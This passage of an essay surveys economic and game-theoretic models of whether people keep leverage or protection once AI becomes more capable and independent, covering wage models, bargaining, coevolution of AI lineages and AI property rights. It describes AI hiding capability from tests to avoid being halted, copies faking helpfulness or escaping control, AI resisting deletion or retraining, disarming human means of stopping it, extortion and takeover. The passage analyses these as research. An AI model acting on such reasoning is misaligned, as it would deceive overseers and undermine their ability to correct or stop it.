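The example also shows how the argument could fail. An agent can write the clerk's ten letters in 15 minutes, so no firm will pay her more for an hour than it pays for 15 minutes of an agent's time. If an agent costs $100 an hour, she can earn up to $25. If agents become so plentiful that an hour costs $1, she can earn up to 25 cents. A defender of Smith's view can reply that the price of an agent's time depends on what else the agent could be doing, not on how cheaply it runs, and that new uses for AI may keep that price high.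 Nobody knows whether demand will keep up with supply.

In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, Steve Newman objects that the principle relies on simplifying assumptions, which fail when AI is strong enough. The clerk example, for instance, leaves out the time it takes to work with people. If an agent needs 15 minutes to brief the clerk and check her replies, it might as well write them itself, and she isn't worth hiring at any wage.

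Smith acknowledges that people could still be in trouble if AI competes with them for scarce resources, such as land for crops or electricity for farm machinery. Horses faced this problem. Around 1915, roughly a quarter of American cropland grew feed for horses and mules, and farmers found other uses for it once they had tractors. One solution is for a government to limit how much land and energy data centres can use, but it would have to maintain that limit, so people's wages would then depend on their political influence.

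### Wages when AI can do all the work

Two economic models examine what happens to wages when AI can do every task. In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), tasks differ in how much computation they require, and AI becomes able to do those that require more over time. Automation lowers wages by crowding workers into the remaining tasks, while the accumulation of machines and other capital raises wages by making those tasks more valuable.

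In the model's main AGI scenario, AI learns to do everything within 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before the last tasks are automated, a path much like that of the American horse population. A worker then earns only what a machine doing the same work would earn, while the economy grows by 18% a year. If wages stayed flat at that level, labour's share of the economy would halve about every four years. If full automation takes 5 years instead of 20, wages collapse after about 3. In another scenario, AI quickly learns most tasks but a long tail of difficult ones remains, so wages collapse and later recover. The results depend heavily on whether such a tail exists, which can't be determined from the model.

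Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about pay. He divides work into bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, and supplementary work, which it can grow without. As computing power expands, AI takes over all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some supplementary work because the computing power is more valuable elsewhere. Wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker, just as the clerk's wage depended on 15 minutes of an agent's time.

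Restrepo told Fortune (2026) that average wages would be higher than before AGI if computing power and human skill were the only scarce resources. The rough reasoning is that people could keep producing for one another as before, so they would work with AI only if it paid better. The condition matters because people who can't afford land or energy can't go on as before, which is Smith's exception again. Average wages can also rise while many people's wages fall.

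Even in this favourable case, labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, describe the result as growth decoupled from human labour. That would greatly reduce people's leverage. In Restrepo's long run, output is what computers produce plus what people produce, so if everyone stopped working, output would fall only by labour's share. If that share were 1%, a general strike would reduce output by 1%, whereas a general strike today would stop nearly everything, including much of what machines do. People could have jobs and live comfortably on their wages but be unable to bargain with anyone.

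Workers can have leverage even when their total wages are small. Harbour pilots earn a tiny part of what a port takes in, but ships can't dock safely without them. The technicians who keep chip factories and power grids running could likewise slow AI down by refusing to work, as long as AI and robots can't replace them. But they might use that power only to win better pay for themselves, which wouldn't help the clerk.

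## A model of when being needed stops protecting humans

If a general strike would reduce output by only 1%, workers as a group still have some leverage, but it may be too little to protect them. Whether it is enough depends on how much AI systems would lose without people, compared with what people need from those systems. Mohseni makes this comparison in a bargaining model, published as a preprint in November 2026. He treats being needed and being able to inflict damage as two sources of the same leverage, and works out when that leverage leaves people at least as well off as they were before advanced AI existed.

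Biologists call a relationship that benefits both partners a mutualism. Bees get nectar from flowers, for example, and flowers get their pollen carried to other flowers. Mohseni asks whether a mutualism between humans and AI could last if the AI cared nothing about humans and dealt with them only because it benefited from doing so.

### The parts of the model

Humans and AI divide one unit of resources, which stands for land, energy, materials and anything else that both can use. Humans get a share x, and the AI gets the rest. How well off humans are depends on their share:

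human welfare = 1 − e^(−sx)

The number s measures how much people can do with a given amount of resources. Welfare rises steeply with resources at first and then flattens, because a person's first meal is worth more to them than their fifth. Before advanced AI, humans had all the resources (x = 1) and s was 1, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63, which is the pre-AI baseline.

AI raises s, since better medicines, crops and machines let people live well on less. If s rises to 10, humans could keep only 0.1 of all resources and be no worse off than before, at 0.63, because 10 × 0.1 = 1.

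The AI's capability, κ, is how much of its goal it achieves with one unit of resources. Its independence, θ, is the fraction of that productivity it would keep without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. An AI with θ = 0.6 would lose 40% of its productivity without humans, so its dependence on them is 0.4. Humans need a minimum share of resources to keep their labour and institutions going. This share, the upkeep threshold, is 0.05 in the examples below.

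The model also needs a disagreement point for each side, which is the welfare it would have if bargaining failed. People could lose part of what they had before the AI arrived, either in a fight or because the AI outbid them for land and energy. If they would lose half of their former welfare of 0.63, their disagreement point is about 0.32. They would then be better off accepting any deal worth more than 0.32, even one that left them worse off than before the AI arrived. Carthage was in a similar position when it gave up Sardinia to avoid a war with Rome.

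### How much dependence is enough

Suppose that the AI has no alignment, so it gives humans resources only in return for something, and that a failed bargain costs it nothing beyond their cooperation. If it gives humans a share x and they cooperate, it achieves κ(1 − x). If it keeps everything and does without them, it achieves κθ. Cooperation is therefore worth the price only if x is less than 1 − θ. Humans, for their part, need more than the share that restores their old welfare, which Mohseni writes as x_h. A deal that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other exists only if

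θ < 1 − (the larger of x_h and the upkeep threshold)

Exchange can be enough only if the fraction of its output that the AI would lose without people is larger than the fraction of resources that people need. In the example people need 0.1, so independence (θ) must be below 0.9. An AI with θ = 0.6 could give people up to 0.4 in exchange, four times what they need. An AI with θ = 0.95 would give at most 0.05, which is too little.

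Capability doesn't appear in this condition. An extremely capable AI that can't run without human technicians has as much reason to pay them as a weak one does, because greater capability multiplies what it achieves by the same factor with or without them. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking both how capable AI is and how much of its labour, chips and power still depends on people. In an economy where people add only 1%, exchange could protect them only if they could regain their old standard of living with less than a hundredth of all resources, which requires s to be above 100.

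The condition also limits two of the more hopeful economic arguments. Comparative advantage implies that people will add something to production, so θ will be below 1, but the condition requires them to add more than they need. Competition among AI systems for human workers can raise pay, but only to a share of 1 − θ, however many systems bid. That share is the full value of human help, so a bidder that pays it gains nothing from the deal.

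People who can damage the AI's output have a second kind of leverage. If a failed bargain would cost the AI a fraction γ of its full output, the AI can accept a deal that keeps people above the baseline only if

x_h < (1 − θ) + γ

The two kinds of leverage add up. An AI with θ = 0.95 wouldn't give people enough for their work alone, but if they could also destroy 8% of its output, it would give them as much as 0.13 to avoid a breakdown. When the AI is fully independent of people's work, only the threat remains, and people would have to be able to destroy more than a tenth of its output to get enough.

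Mohseni assumes that this fraction shrinks as AI becomes more capable. Damage worth 20 units is a fifth of an output of 100 but only a fiftieth of an output of 1,000. However, the fraction doesn't shrink for every threat. Cutting the power to half of all data centres would stop about half of what they do, however capable their models are. The assumption is therefore partly a prediction that people will lose such broad means of stopping AI. An AI that pays people only because they can threaten it would be better off without them, so it has a reason to take those means away.

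### Who gets the benefit

Even when a good deal is possible, the two sides may settle on a worse one, depending on their bargaining power. In this model, bargaining power includes patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position. An AI with nearly all of it would pay humans as little as it could while keeping them at work. With the upkeep threshold at 0.05 and s at 10, human welfare would be about 0.39, well below 0.63. This could happen even if the AI depended on humans completely, as lords depended on their serfs.

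Mohseni traces one path on which AI gradually becomes more capable, more independent and better at bargaining. On that path s is 3, so people need a third of all resources. A good deal remains possible until independence reaches about 0.67, but the deal the two sides reach falls below the baseline at only about 0.34. He also tested more than 16,000 combinations of assumptions. A good deal was possible in 62% of them, but the two sides reached one in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and aren't forecasts.

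People's leverage also depends on whether they compete to supply the help. If the AI can buy the same work from several identical groups, each has a reason to undercut the others until the one that gets the job earns no more than its disagreement point, however badly the AI needs the work. People have leverage when they control a chokepoint, meaning something the AI can't get elsewhere. A port's harbour pilots, for example, have leverage if they negotiate together instead of competing for each ship.

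In one computed example, capability is 100 and an elite of 5% of the population controls a chokepoint such as computing hardware. The elite stays above the baseline without any alignment until the AI is 92% independent. The majority stays above it only if the AI's alignment is at least 0.81 when the AI is 50% independent, and at least 0.96 when it is 90% independent. Much of this gap comes from assuming that the majority bargains less effectively and would lose more in a conflict. If the majority matched the elite in both respects, it would need no alignment at 50% independence. Organising could therefore help the majority a great deal, provided it happens while the AI still needs them.

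### How much alignment would have to replace leverage

Once the AI is fully independent and people can't damage it, only alignment can keep them above the baseline. Mohseni calculates the least that could be enough. Leaving people a share of 0.1 costs the AI 0.1κ of its own goal and produces 0.63 of human welfare. The AI gives weight 1 − α to its goal and α to human welfare, so it prefers this to keeping everything only if

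α × 0.63 > (1 − α) × 0.1κ

At a capability of 10, the AI gives up 1 unit of its goal and needs an α above about 0.61. In general, α must exceed κx_h / (κx_h + 0.63), however the two sides bargain. If the AI has all the bargaining power, α must be higher still, because the AI then picks the share it prefers, and that share must leave people with more than 0.1.

| Capability | Goal output the AI gives up | Lower bound on alignment | Alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
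|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

Like any value of α, the individual numbers depend on the units. Multiplying every figure for human welfare by 100 would reduce the lower bound at a capability of 1,000 from 0.994 to 0.61 without changing the AI's behaviour. The upward trend is more informative, because in any fixed units the alignment required approaches 1 as capability grows.

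That trend depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as AI becomes more capable, the value to it of one more unit of resources grows without limit relative to that unit's value to people at their baseline. An AI that wants to prove as many theorems as possible fits the premise, because it can always use another data centre, and a better theorem-prover gets more theorems out of each one. An AI that wants to keep one museum at the right temperature doesn't fit, because once it had enough resources for that, it could leave the rest to people with almost no setback to its goal, and would need hardly any alignment to do so.

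Money and computing power help with almost any open-ended goal, which supports part of the premise. The premise also depends on two assumptions, that AI will have open-ended goals and that resources will keep becoming more valuable to it. When Mohseni repeated his tests with goals whose value didn't grow with capability, no combination required an alignment of 0.9 or more. In the cases where AI was strongest and most independent, the median alignment required fell from 0.98 to 0.51.

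Some of the goals that AI systems pick up by accident may take little to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of an AI that wants high scores for its work. Its developers could award them as long as they didn't catch it behaving dangerously, and it would then have less reason to cheat. But developers have to find out what an AI wants, which it may have reasons to hide. The essay describes two offers of such a deal to Claude 4.6 Opus, which mostly denied having preferences of its own, though once it reluctantly chose a donation to charity. Satisfying these goals could also leave an AI freer to pursue any ambitious ones it has. Redwood Research doesn't expect the method to keep working once AI is vastly more powerful than humanity.

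Training may also make an AI care about a stand-in for human welfare, such as how satisfied people say they are. This lowers the AI's effective alignment in the bargain. If α is nominally 0.9 but the stand-in responds only half as strongly as welfare itself, the AI bargains as if α were about 0.82.

### Stopping in time

In another part of the model, people choose between halting AI development, which preserves their current deal, and letting a stronger AI emerge and bargaining with it later. They halt whenever they expect the later deal to be worse, even if both sides could gain from continuing. This is the commitment problem again, and a promise the AI couldn't break would solve it. Mohseni advises setting up any such promise while people can still halt development, because a stronger AI would have more say over its terms and might find ways around it.

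A moderate amount of alignment can make the problem worse. In an example where capability rises from 2 to 100, Mohseni varied how independent the later AI would be and how well it would bargain. People halted, at a loss to both sides, in 65% of cases when the AI had no alignment and in 86% when its alignment, α, was 0.8. The more aligned AI had given them a better first deal, so they had more to lose. These halts disappeared only when α passed about 0.995.

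People also have to know when to stop an AI. Suppose they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, and that tests catch an AI hiding its ability 30% of the time. If continuing is worth 100 to the AI, hiding gives it a 70% chance of continuing, so it will hide as long as it gives up less than 70 in value by doing so. An aligned AI has the same reason to hide, and perhaps a stronger one if it expects to do people a lot of good. A low score therefore doesn't show that an AI is weak, and catching an AI hiding its ability doesn't show that it is misaligned.

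This result assumes that highly capable AI is fairly rare and that people halt development because of capability alone. Today, however, companies mostly release the models that score well and drop those that don't, so a model trying to stay in use has a reason to look capable. The incentive to hide capability would grow if governments or companies adopted rules that stopped development at a given test score. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt only on capability.

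### Helping humans as insurance

Mohseni's AI has a goal and bargains. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a preprint from the same month, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask what would happen if there were no bargaining and some kinds of AI became more common than others. They start with Samuel Butler's 1863 suggestion that machines might treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them. Lo and Zhao find that dependence can favour kindness, but only if people help the AI systems that have helped them and withhold help from the rest.

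The model describes lineages, groups of AI copies that share the same weights and infrastructure, such as one company's model family. Copies earn the resources needed to make more copies. In each cycle of training and deployment, a copy either uses some of its resources to help humans or uses all of them to multiply. Lo and Zhao call the first kind "aligned", but they are describing only its behavior, not its goals, so "helpful" is clearer here.

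Helping slows a lineage's growth, so we would expect selfish lineages to outgrow helpful ones. If helpful copies make humanity richer and better at maintaining data centres, selfish copies benefit just as much without slowing their own growth. To keep up, a helpful lineage needs some advantage that its rivals don't get.

In the model, that advantage comes from disasters. A single software flaw or power failure can disable all the copies that share weights and data centres, and people then decide which ones to restore. Helping slows a lineage's growth in every normal cycle, but if people favour the helpful copies, it allows the lineage to recover after a disaster. A lineage with no helpful copies can grow faster for years and then lose everything at once. In one simulation with perfectly targeted repairs, the entirely selfish lineage vanished at the first disaster, and a lineage in which half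 the copies were helpful eventually became the most common.

When repairs are the only thing people offer, the fastest-growing lineage has this proportion of helpful copies:

helpful share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − a + R) / (2a − 1)

If the result is negative, the share is zero. Here p is the chance of a shared failure in any cycle, and c is the fraction of its resources that a copy gives up by helping. People restore a helpful copy with probability a, the targeting accuracy, and a selfish copy with probability 1 − a. R is the AI's own ability to recover, divided by the recovery that people can provide.

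Suppose that failures happen in 2% of cycles and helping costs 10%. With perfect targeting and no self-repair, the helpful share is 0.02/0.1, or 20%. It reaches zero in either of two ways:

- **Poor targeting.** If accuracy falls below about 86%, helping doesn't pay, even for AI that can't repair itself at all.
- **Self-repair.** If AI can provide about a fifth as much recovery as people can, helping doesn't pay, even when targeting is perfect.

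AI could cross the second threshold without getting any better at repairing itself. If the number of copies keeps growing but the number of human repair crews doesn't, each copy gets less human help, and R rises. Lineages could also put resources into their own repair systems. Once that protects them more than using the same resources to help people, the model predicts an abrupt switch from helping people to self-repair.

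Targeting has its own weakness, because it's a public good. Someone has to check which AI systems have really helped people, but those who don't check benefit too. In the model, people inherit the habit of checking or not checking. If everyone benefits equally, the checkers gradually die out. If checkers keep enough of the benefit for themselves, the habit can survive, but only once enough people have it to make AI helpful.

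Inheritance is an odd way to represent what companies, customers and inspectors do, since they can change their behaviour within months. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that more complex institutions might change the result. But the free-rider problem remains even without inheritance, because a firm that buys an AI system for its accounts has little reason to pay to investigate how that system treats everyone else.

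The focus on repairs also leaves out the main way people support AI today, which is paying for it. Lo and Zhao show that if targeted rewards in normal times cover the cost of helping, the fastest-growing lineage is entirely helpful. With 90% accurate targeting and a cost of 10%, a reward worth 12.5% of a copy's normal earnings would be enough. In the 400,000 random combinations of assumptions they tried, repairs alone made AI helpful enough for human survival in 2.4% of cases, and adding a 20% reward raised this to 36%. These results suggest that customers could matter more than repair crews, though the percentages aren't probabilities either.

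People can also punish copies they judge to be selfish by limiting their deployment, but harsher penalties aren't always better. Suppose people misjudge a tenth of copies, and a copy's growth falls by 10% if it helps, 15% if it fakes helpfulness, and 20% if it escapes human control. Genuine helpers then grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56% of a copy's growth. With a smaller penalty, openly selfish copies grow fastest. With a larger one, fakers outgrow genuine helpers, because people sometimes punish genuine helpers by mistake.

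### Why complete dependence still limits the damage

AI may become somewhat helpful and still do people more harm than good. In Lo and Zhao's model, helpful AI copies make the human population grow faster and selfish ones make it shrink, and both effects strengthen as the number of AI copies per person rises. The mix of copies that spreads fastest may contain too few helpful ones for people to survive.

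But if AI can't repair itself at all, it can't drive the human population to zero. As the population falls, fewer people are left to restore failed systems, so each disaster destroys more AI. The harm then eases and people recover. This doesn't require AI to be kind, or even to notice that it depends on people. In one simulation, only 20% of copies were helpful, less than the 32% people needed, and the two populations rose and fell in turn. This prevents extinction, but it doesn't keep people safe during the declines.

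If AI can repair itself well enough to grow without people, being needed no longer protects them, and the outcome can depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from one starting point, varying only when disasters struck. In 52% of the simulations, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations to sustain human growth. Early disasters helped people by slowing AI's growth, which gave the human population time to expand and become more useful for repairs.

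### What the two models have in common

Mohseni asks whether people are as well off as before, while Lo and Zhao ask whether they survive and multiply. A small, comfortable population that was slowly shrinking could meet the first standard but not the second. For the main results, Mohseni treats all AI as one party with a goal, which makes most sense if AI systems coordinate. Lo and Zhao's copies act independently and have no foresight. When Lo and Zhao let all the copies in a lineage act together, the lineage becomes either entirely helpful or entirely selfish, and helpfulness is harder to sustain.

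Despite these differences, people in both models need to be able to withhold their help selectively. In Mohseni's model, workers who undercut one another lose their leverage, and in Lo and Zhao's, people who restore every AI system alike reward none of them for helping. Soybean plants have the same problem. They feed bacteria in their root nodules in return for nitrogen, and when the bacteria in one nodule stop supplying it, the plant reduces that nodule's oxygen. If the plant had to feed all its nodules equally, bacteria that supplied nothing would do best.

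Mohseni assumes that AI will become independent of people, and Lo and Zhao work out what follows if it does, so neither model shows that it will. Neither model has been fitted to data, and Lo and Zhao say that numbers such as the rate of shared failures are hard to estimate. The models are more useful for showing which facts matter than for predicting when protection would end.

### Unequal partners that stay together

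One objection is that some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted, so people could also have a lasting place alongside much more capable AI. For example, mitochondria, which supply energy inside the cells of animals and plants, descend from free-living bacteria that moved into a larger cell well over a billion years ago.

Mohseni replies that such partnerships last either because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or because it controls the weaker one's reproduction. That need can end. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way of doing the one essential job they still did. American horses became much rarer after tractors replaced them. Farmers keep cattle by controlling their reproduction. Most of the mitochondria's genes have moved into the cell's nucleus, so the host largely controls them too. People who survived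 through this kind of control would live on terms that AI set.

Almost all complex cells have kept their mitochondria, which suggests that dependence can last a very long time if a replacement is hard to find. But engineers, unlike evolution, look for replacements on purpose, and AI companies already have commercial reasons to automate the human work their systems rely on.

### Humans who are cheap to keep

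If AI multiplied the world's output by a thousand, supporting everyone at today's standard of living would take only a tenth of a percent of it. Some argue that AI would surely spare that much.

Growth does reduce the alignment that people need. If human productivity, s, rose as fast as AI capability, the requirement in the earlier table would stay between 0.61 and 0.73 instead of approaching 1. But an AI with no alignment has no reason to support people, even if doing so takes few of its resources. Similarly, most billionaires could easily afford to feed every pigeon in their city but don't. The resources needed to support a person also can't keep falling forever. Better farming can reduce the land needed to grow a person's food, but each person still needs about 2,000 calories a day.

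### AI that leaves humans alone

An AI that doesn't need people might ignore them. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argues that as people lose influence, they become easier to harm, but there is also less reason to harm them. He points out that hunter-gatherers today rarely get in the way of anyone's plans, but other people might well oppose them if hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments.

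Mohseni accepts that if AI can get everything it wants without taking anything from people, they keep what they had before. The relationship is then no longer a mutualism, but nobody is worse off. People lose out only if AI wants the same land, energy or materials, as an AI with insatiable goals would. The history of hunter-gatherers supports this. They once lived on every continent except Antarctica and now have only a small part of that land, largely because farmers and ranchers wanted it, and they didn't get it back when they stopped being a threat.

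A critic in the comments under *Consider granting AIs freedom* adds that a peaceful bargain could amount to extortion. An AI could demand money for not starting a pandemic, then demand more five minutes later, and the terms would get worse as people became less able to resist. Barnett replies that AI would create so much wealth that people would still be better off than if it had never existed, and could at least enjoy a comfortable retirement. He concedes that he hasn't fully defended this. In Mohseni's model, a larger total doesn't help people whose share depends on leverage they no longer have, so a defence would need to explain how people would keep their share without that leverage.

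Even a comfortable retirement might not satisfy people who also want to correct the AI when it does something they object to. Mohseni adds this to the model by giving control a weight in human welfare, and assumes that no amount of consumption makes up for losing all control. Suppose control has a weight of 0.3 and the AI would otherwise achieve its goal completely. If full control gave people a 10% chance of correcting the AI, an AI with all the bargaining power would accept full control only if its alignment were at least 0.25. If the chance of correction were 50%, the requirement would rise to about 0.63. More effective oversight interferes more with the AI's goal, so the AI has to care more about people to accept it. This requirement doesn't grow with the AI's capability, and it applies even if the AI's own goal is easy to satisfy.

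## Protection through shared law, property and trade

A retired widow can keep her house even though she couldn't defend it by force and nobody needs her work. The law protects owners even if they are neither strong nor useful, and some writers hope it could protect people the same way once AI agents are stronger than they are. But the widow relies on police who are stronger than any burglar. People might have nobody stronger than the agents to call, so the agents would need their own reasons to obey the law. Robin Hanson thinks they would have such a reason, because they would need rules among themselves. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein think the agents could gain more from trading with people than from attacking them.

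### Retiring among strangers

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson asks readers to imagine having to move to another country. Most would look for neighbours who made good things cheaply and didn't steal, and few would choose a country because its people were stupid or sickly, or because they gave the right answers in a survey of values. Hanson thinks people should likewise want AI systems to be as capable as possible but law-abiding. He argues that if the systems get what they want mainly by trading for it, it doesn't much matter what they want.

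Once AI is vastly more capable than people, people will have few skills to sell. Like retirees choosing a country to live in, they will rely on what they own, so they will mainly need AI systems to respect their property. Hanson thinks people will be safe if AI systems deal with them under the same law that the systems use to keep the peace among themselves. The economy would be so rich that even a small income could buy a comfortable life.

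In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (AXRP, 2026), the host Daniel Filan describes a similar future, and Assadi accepts his description. AI systems would work alongside people for a few decades and then do nearly all the work, while people would live on income from land and companies. People wouldn't own the AI systems, which would have their own property.

This arrangement protects people only to the extent that they own something. The World Inequality Lab estimates that the poorest half of the world's people own about 2% of its wealth. A farm labourer with no land or savings would gain little from secure property rights if her wages collapsed, unless a government gave her a share of someone else's income. Hanson also concedes that values matter a little when newcomers compete for the same scarce goods, as when they crowd a favourite hiking trail. AI agents that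 wanted land would make landowners richer and tenants poorer without breaking any law.

### Why both sides might attack

Hanson doesn't explain in detail why a stronger party would keep to the law. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to look for a reason. As in Goldstein's theory of war, the AI systems they consider are misaligned and about as powerful as humanity.

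Under current law, such a system is the property of the company that made it. The company can delete or retrain it at will, and has good reason to, because a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. A system that foresees this has a reason to resist and, because governments would help the company, to disable many people besides its owner.

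Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AI as two players. Each can attack, meaning try to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. In each cell below, the human payoff comes first.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **Humans ignore AI** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

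If the AI ignores humans, humans get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by ignoring it. If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking back and nothing otherwise. Whatever the AI does, humans do better by attacking, and the same is true for the AI. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

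The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. They reflect assumptions that the winner takes over the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of those resources, and that it's better to attack than to be attacked. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a milder game, but they chose this one partly because it's the hardest to escape.

Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects people to delete it if they can. People could instead promise not to delete it, while still making it work for them. In one example, an obedient AI would get 1,500 under this promise instead of the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans would get 3,500 instead of the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if an unopposed attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such promise could work, because the AI would need more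 than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, with only 3,999 to divide.

The AI might not believe the promise anyway. People lose whatever it gains from better treatment, so they would always be tempted to take the promise back, especially if they expected the AI to become more dangerous later.

### From one game to thousands of trades

Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend giving AI systems rights that benefit both them and humans. AI systems would be able to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harmed them, as companies already can. Humans and AI systems couldn't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it. But they could make small bargains that a court could enforce, such as trading computing time for a vaccine.

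Suppose a seller values some goods at 1, a buyer values them at 6, and they agree on a price of 3. If both keep the bargain, each ends up with 3. If one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing, so without a court both will refuse to deal and stay at 1. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but courts can solve it. If contracts are enforceable, a cheat gets only 2, so both sides do best by keeping the bargain.

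A gain of 3 looks trivial beside the 5,000 from a successful attack. However, a side can carry out a successful attack only once, whereas it can trade again tomorrow. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001. The choice between attacking and a long series of trades then looks like this:

| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **Humans trade** | 0 / 5,000 | over 5,000 / over 5,000 |

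Neither side now gains by attacking a partner that intends to keep trading. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Trade turns the dilemma into a problem of trust, and the more trade is worth, the less trust each side needs. If all future trade is worth 6,000 to each side, and the other side will either attack at once or never, trading is better only if the chance that the other side never attacks is above 50%. If trade is worth 20,000, a chance of just over 6% is enough.

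The calculation also assumes that both sides value later trades as much as earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein write that if the sides valued later trades less, they would generally just need more trades. This is true only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. If each trade counted for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000, which is less than the value of attacking. Two sides making millions of trades a day might easily meet the condition, but an AI agent that cared only about this month's results might not.

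Trade also deters attack only if nobody knows in advance when it will end. At the last trade, each side would have only 3 left to lose and would prefer to attack, so each would want to attack before the other does. An AI agent that expected to be strong enough to win safely in five years would have such an end date in mind.

There is some evidence that trade encourages peace among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. But trade doesn't always prevent war. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

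### Too weak or too strong

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI systems of moderate power, for the same reasons as Goldstein does in his theory of war. They expect this middle range to be very wide, partly because even extremely capable systems might gain from human work. If they are wrong, the rights would stop protecting people just as the danger became greatest.

### Could AI agents leave humans out?

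Hanson's argument covers this later period, but only if the agents apply the same law to everyone. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI agents could respect one another's property and ignore people's. A man who takes eggs from his hens doesn't make his neighbours fear for their own belongings. People don't recognise animals as having property rights, and AI agents might see no contradiction in treating people the same way.

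The agents might also have better ways to judge one another than by watching how they treat humans. They could inspect each other's inner workings, or jointly build another AI to enforce their agreements. People probably couldn't tell whether such an AI would cheat them. If one AI system came to dominate all the others, it would not need property law.

The most detailed reply is Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights*. Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize the property in Alaska, which is worth about a trillion dollars. They could amend the Constitution to allow it, and would easily win a civil war. Affection for Alaskans is part of the reason, but he thinks the main one is that people in other states would no longer feel their own property was safe. Few people work or invest if they expect to lose the proceeds, as the Bolsheviks found when they seized factories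 and crops between 1918 and 1921. AI agents that seized people's property would likewise have to worry about losing their own.

Whether they would wonder depends on the rule they inferred from the robbery. If an agent inferred that the strong may rob the less capable, it might worry, because newer models will one day overtake it. But it would have no reason to worry if the rule were that AI agents may rob humans, since it can never become human. A clear boundary between the two groups therefore makes it safer for agents to rob humans.

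Assadi replies that the boundary may not be clear. AI abilities are very uneven. The best models know more trivia than anyone who has ever lived but, when he wrote, still struggled to book a flight. He therefore expects agents to work with people for a long time, in the same organisations and under the same laws. There might be many kinds of agents, some better at coordinating than others, and alliances might include people on every side. An agent with money in a company would also be reluctant to ruin that company's human shareholders. Assadi thinks denying AI systems any rights would sharpen the boundary by giving them all a common grievance.

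He accepts that his argument fails if one system becomes far more capable than all the others, and he puts the chance of an explosion in AI abilities driven by software alone at 5–10%. METR has since attributed most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI. That is some reason to raise the estimate, though a faster research programme falls far short of one system overtaking the world.

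Salib and Goldstein mention a case that partly supports Assadi. The Portuguese Inquisition took the wealth of merchants of Jewish descent, and anyone who had lent money to an imprisoned merchant couldn't get it back. Foreign merchants then became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants in general. Robbing one group hurt others, as Assadi would expect, but not enough to stop the Inquisition, which continued for more than two centuries.

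### Ants, prime numbers and land

Assadi thinks people could be safe even if AI agents bought nothing from them. Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on continued trade, which is harder to imagine if people become very weak compared with AI agents. The AI researcher Katja Grace considers the extreme case of ants in *We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023). Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning pipes, and she argues that we don't hire them mainly because we can't communicate with them. AI agents can talk to people, so they wouldn't have this problem.

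Communication makes a deal possible, but doesn't make it better than the alternatives. A homeowner might hire talking ants to clean the pipes and still not let them keep the kitchen. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in his 2024 essay *The Sun Is Big, but Superintelligences Will Not Spare Earth a Little Sunlight*. Comparative advantage means that two parties can gain more by trading than by leaving each other alone, but not that the stronger party gains more by trading than by taking what the weaker one has. Europeans could have profited from trade with Native Americans, he notes, but Native Americans' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land.

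For example, suppose an AI agent makes a profit of 10 a year by trading with the people of a valley. If it removed them and covered the valley with solar panels, it would make 50. Even if removing them cost 100, the agent would recover that within three years from the extra 40 a year. Trading with the people would still be profitable, but it wouldn't protect them.

Salib and Goldstein largely accept this, and specify when trade would be worth more. They imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. If it is short of computer chips, it can gain by hiring people to maintain its servers and paying them in food or medicine, because keeping people alive doesn't use up chips. If it is short of energy, people use up what it needs, so its best choice is to take the world's power supply and let them starve. An agent that had enough energy this year might run short after building more data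 centres. Salib and Goldstein suggest in a footnote that people could prolong peace with a system that would automatically destroy valuable resources if AI took over. People's leverage would then come from their power to inflict harm rather than from trade.

### Becoming poorer without being robbed

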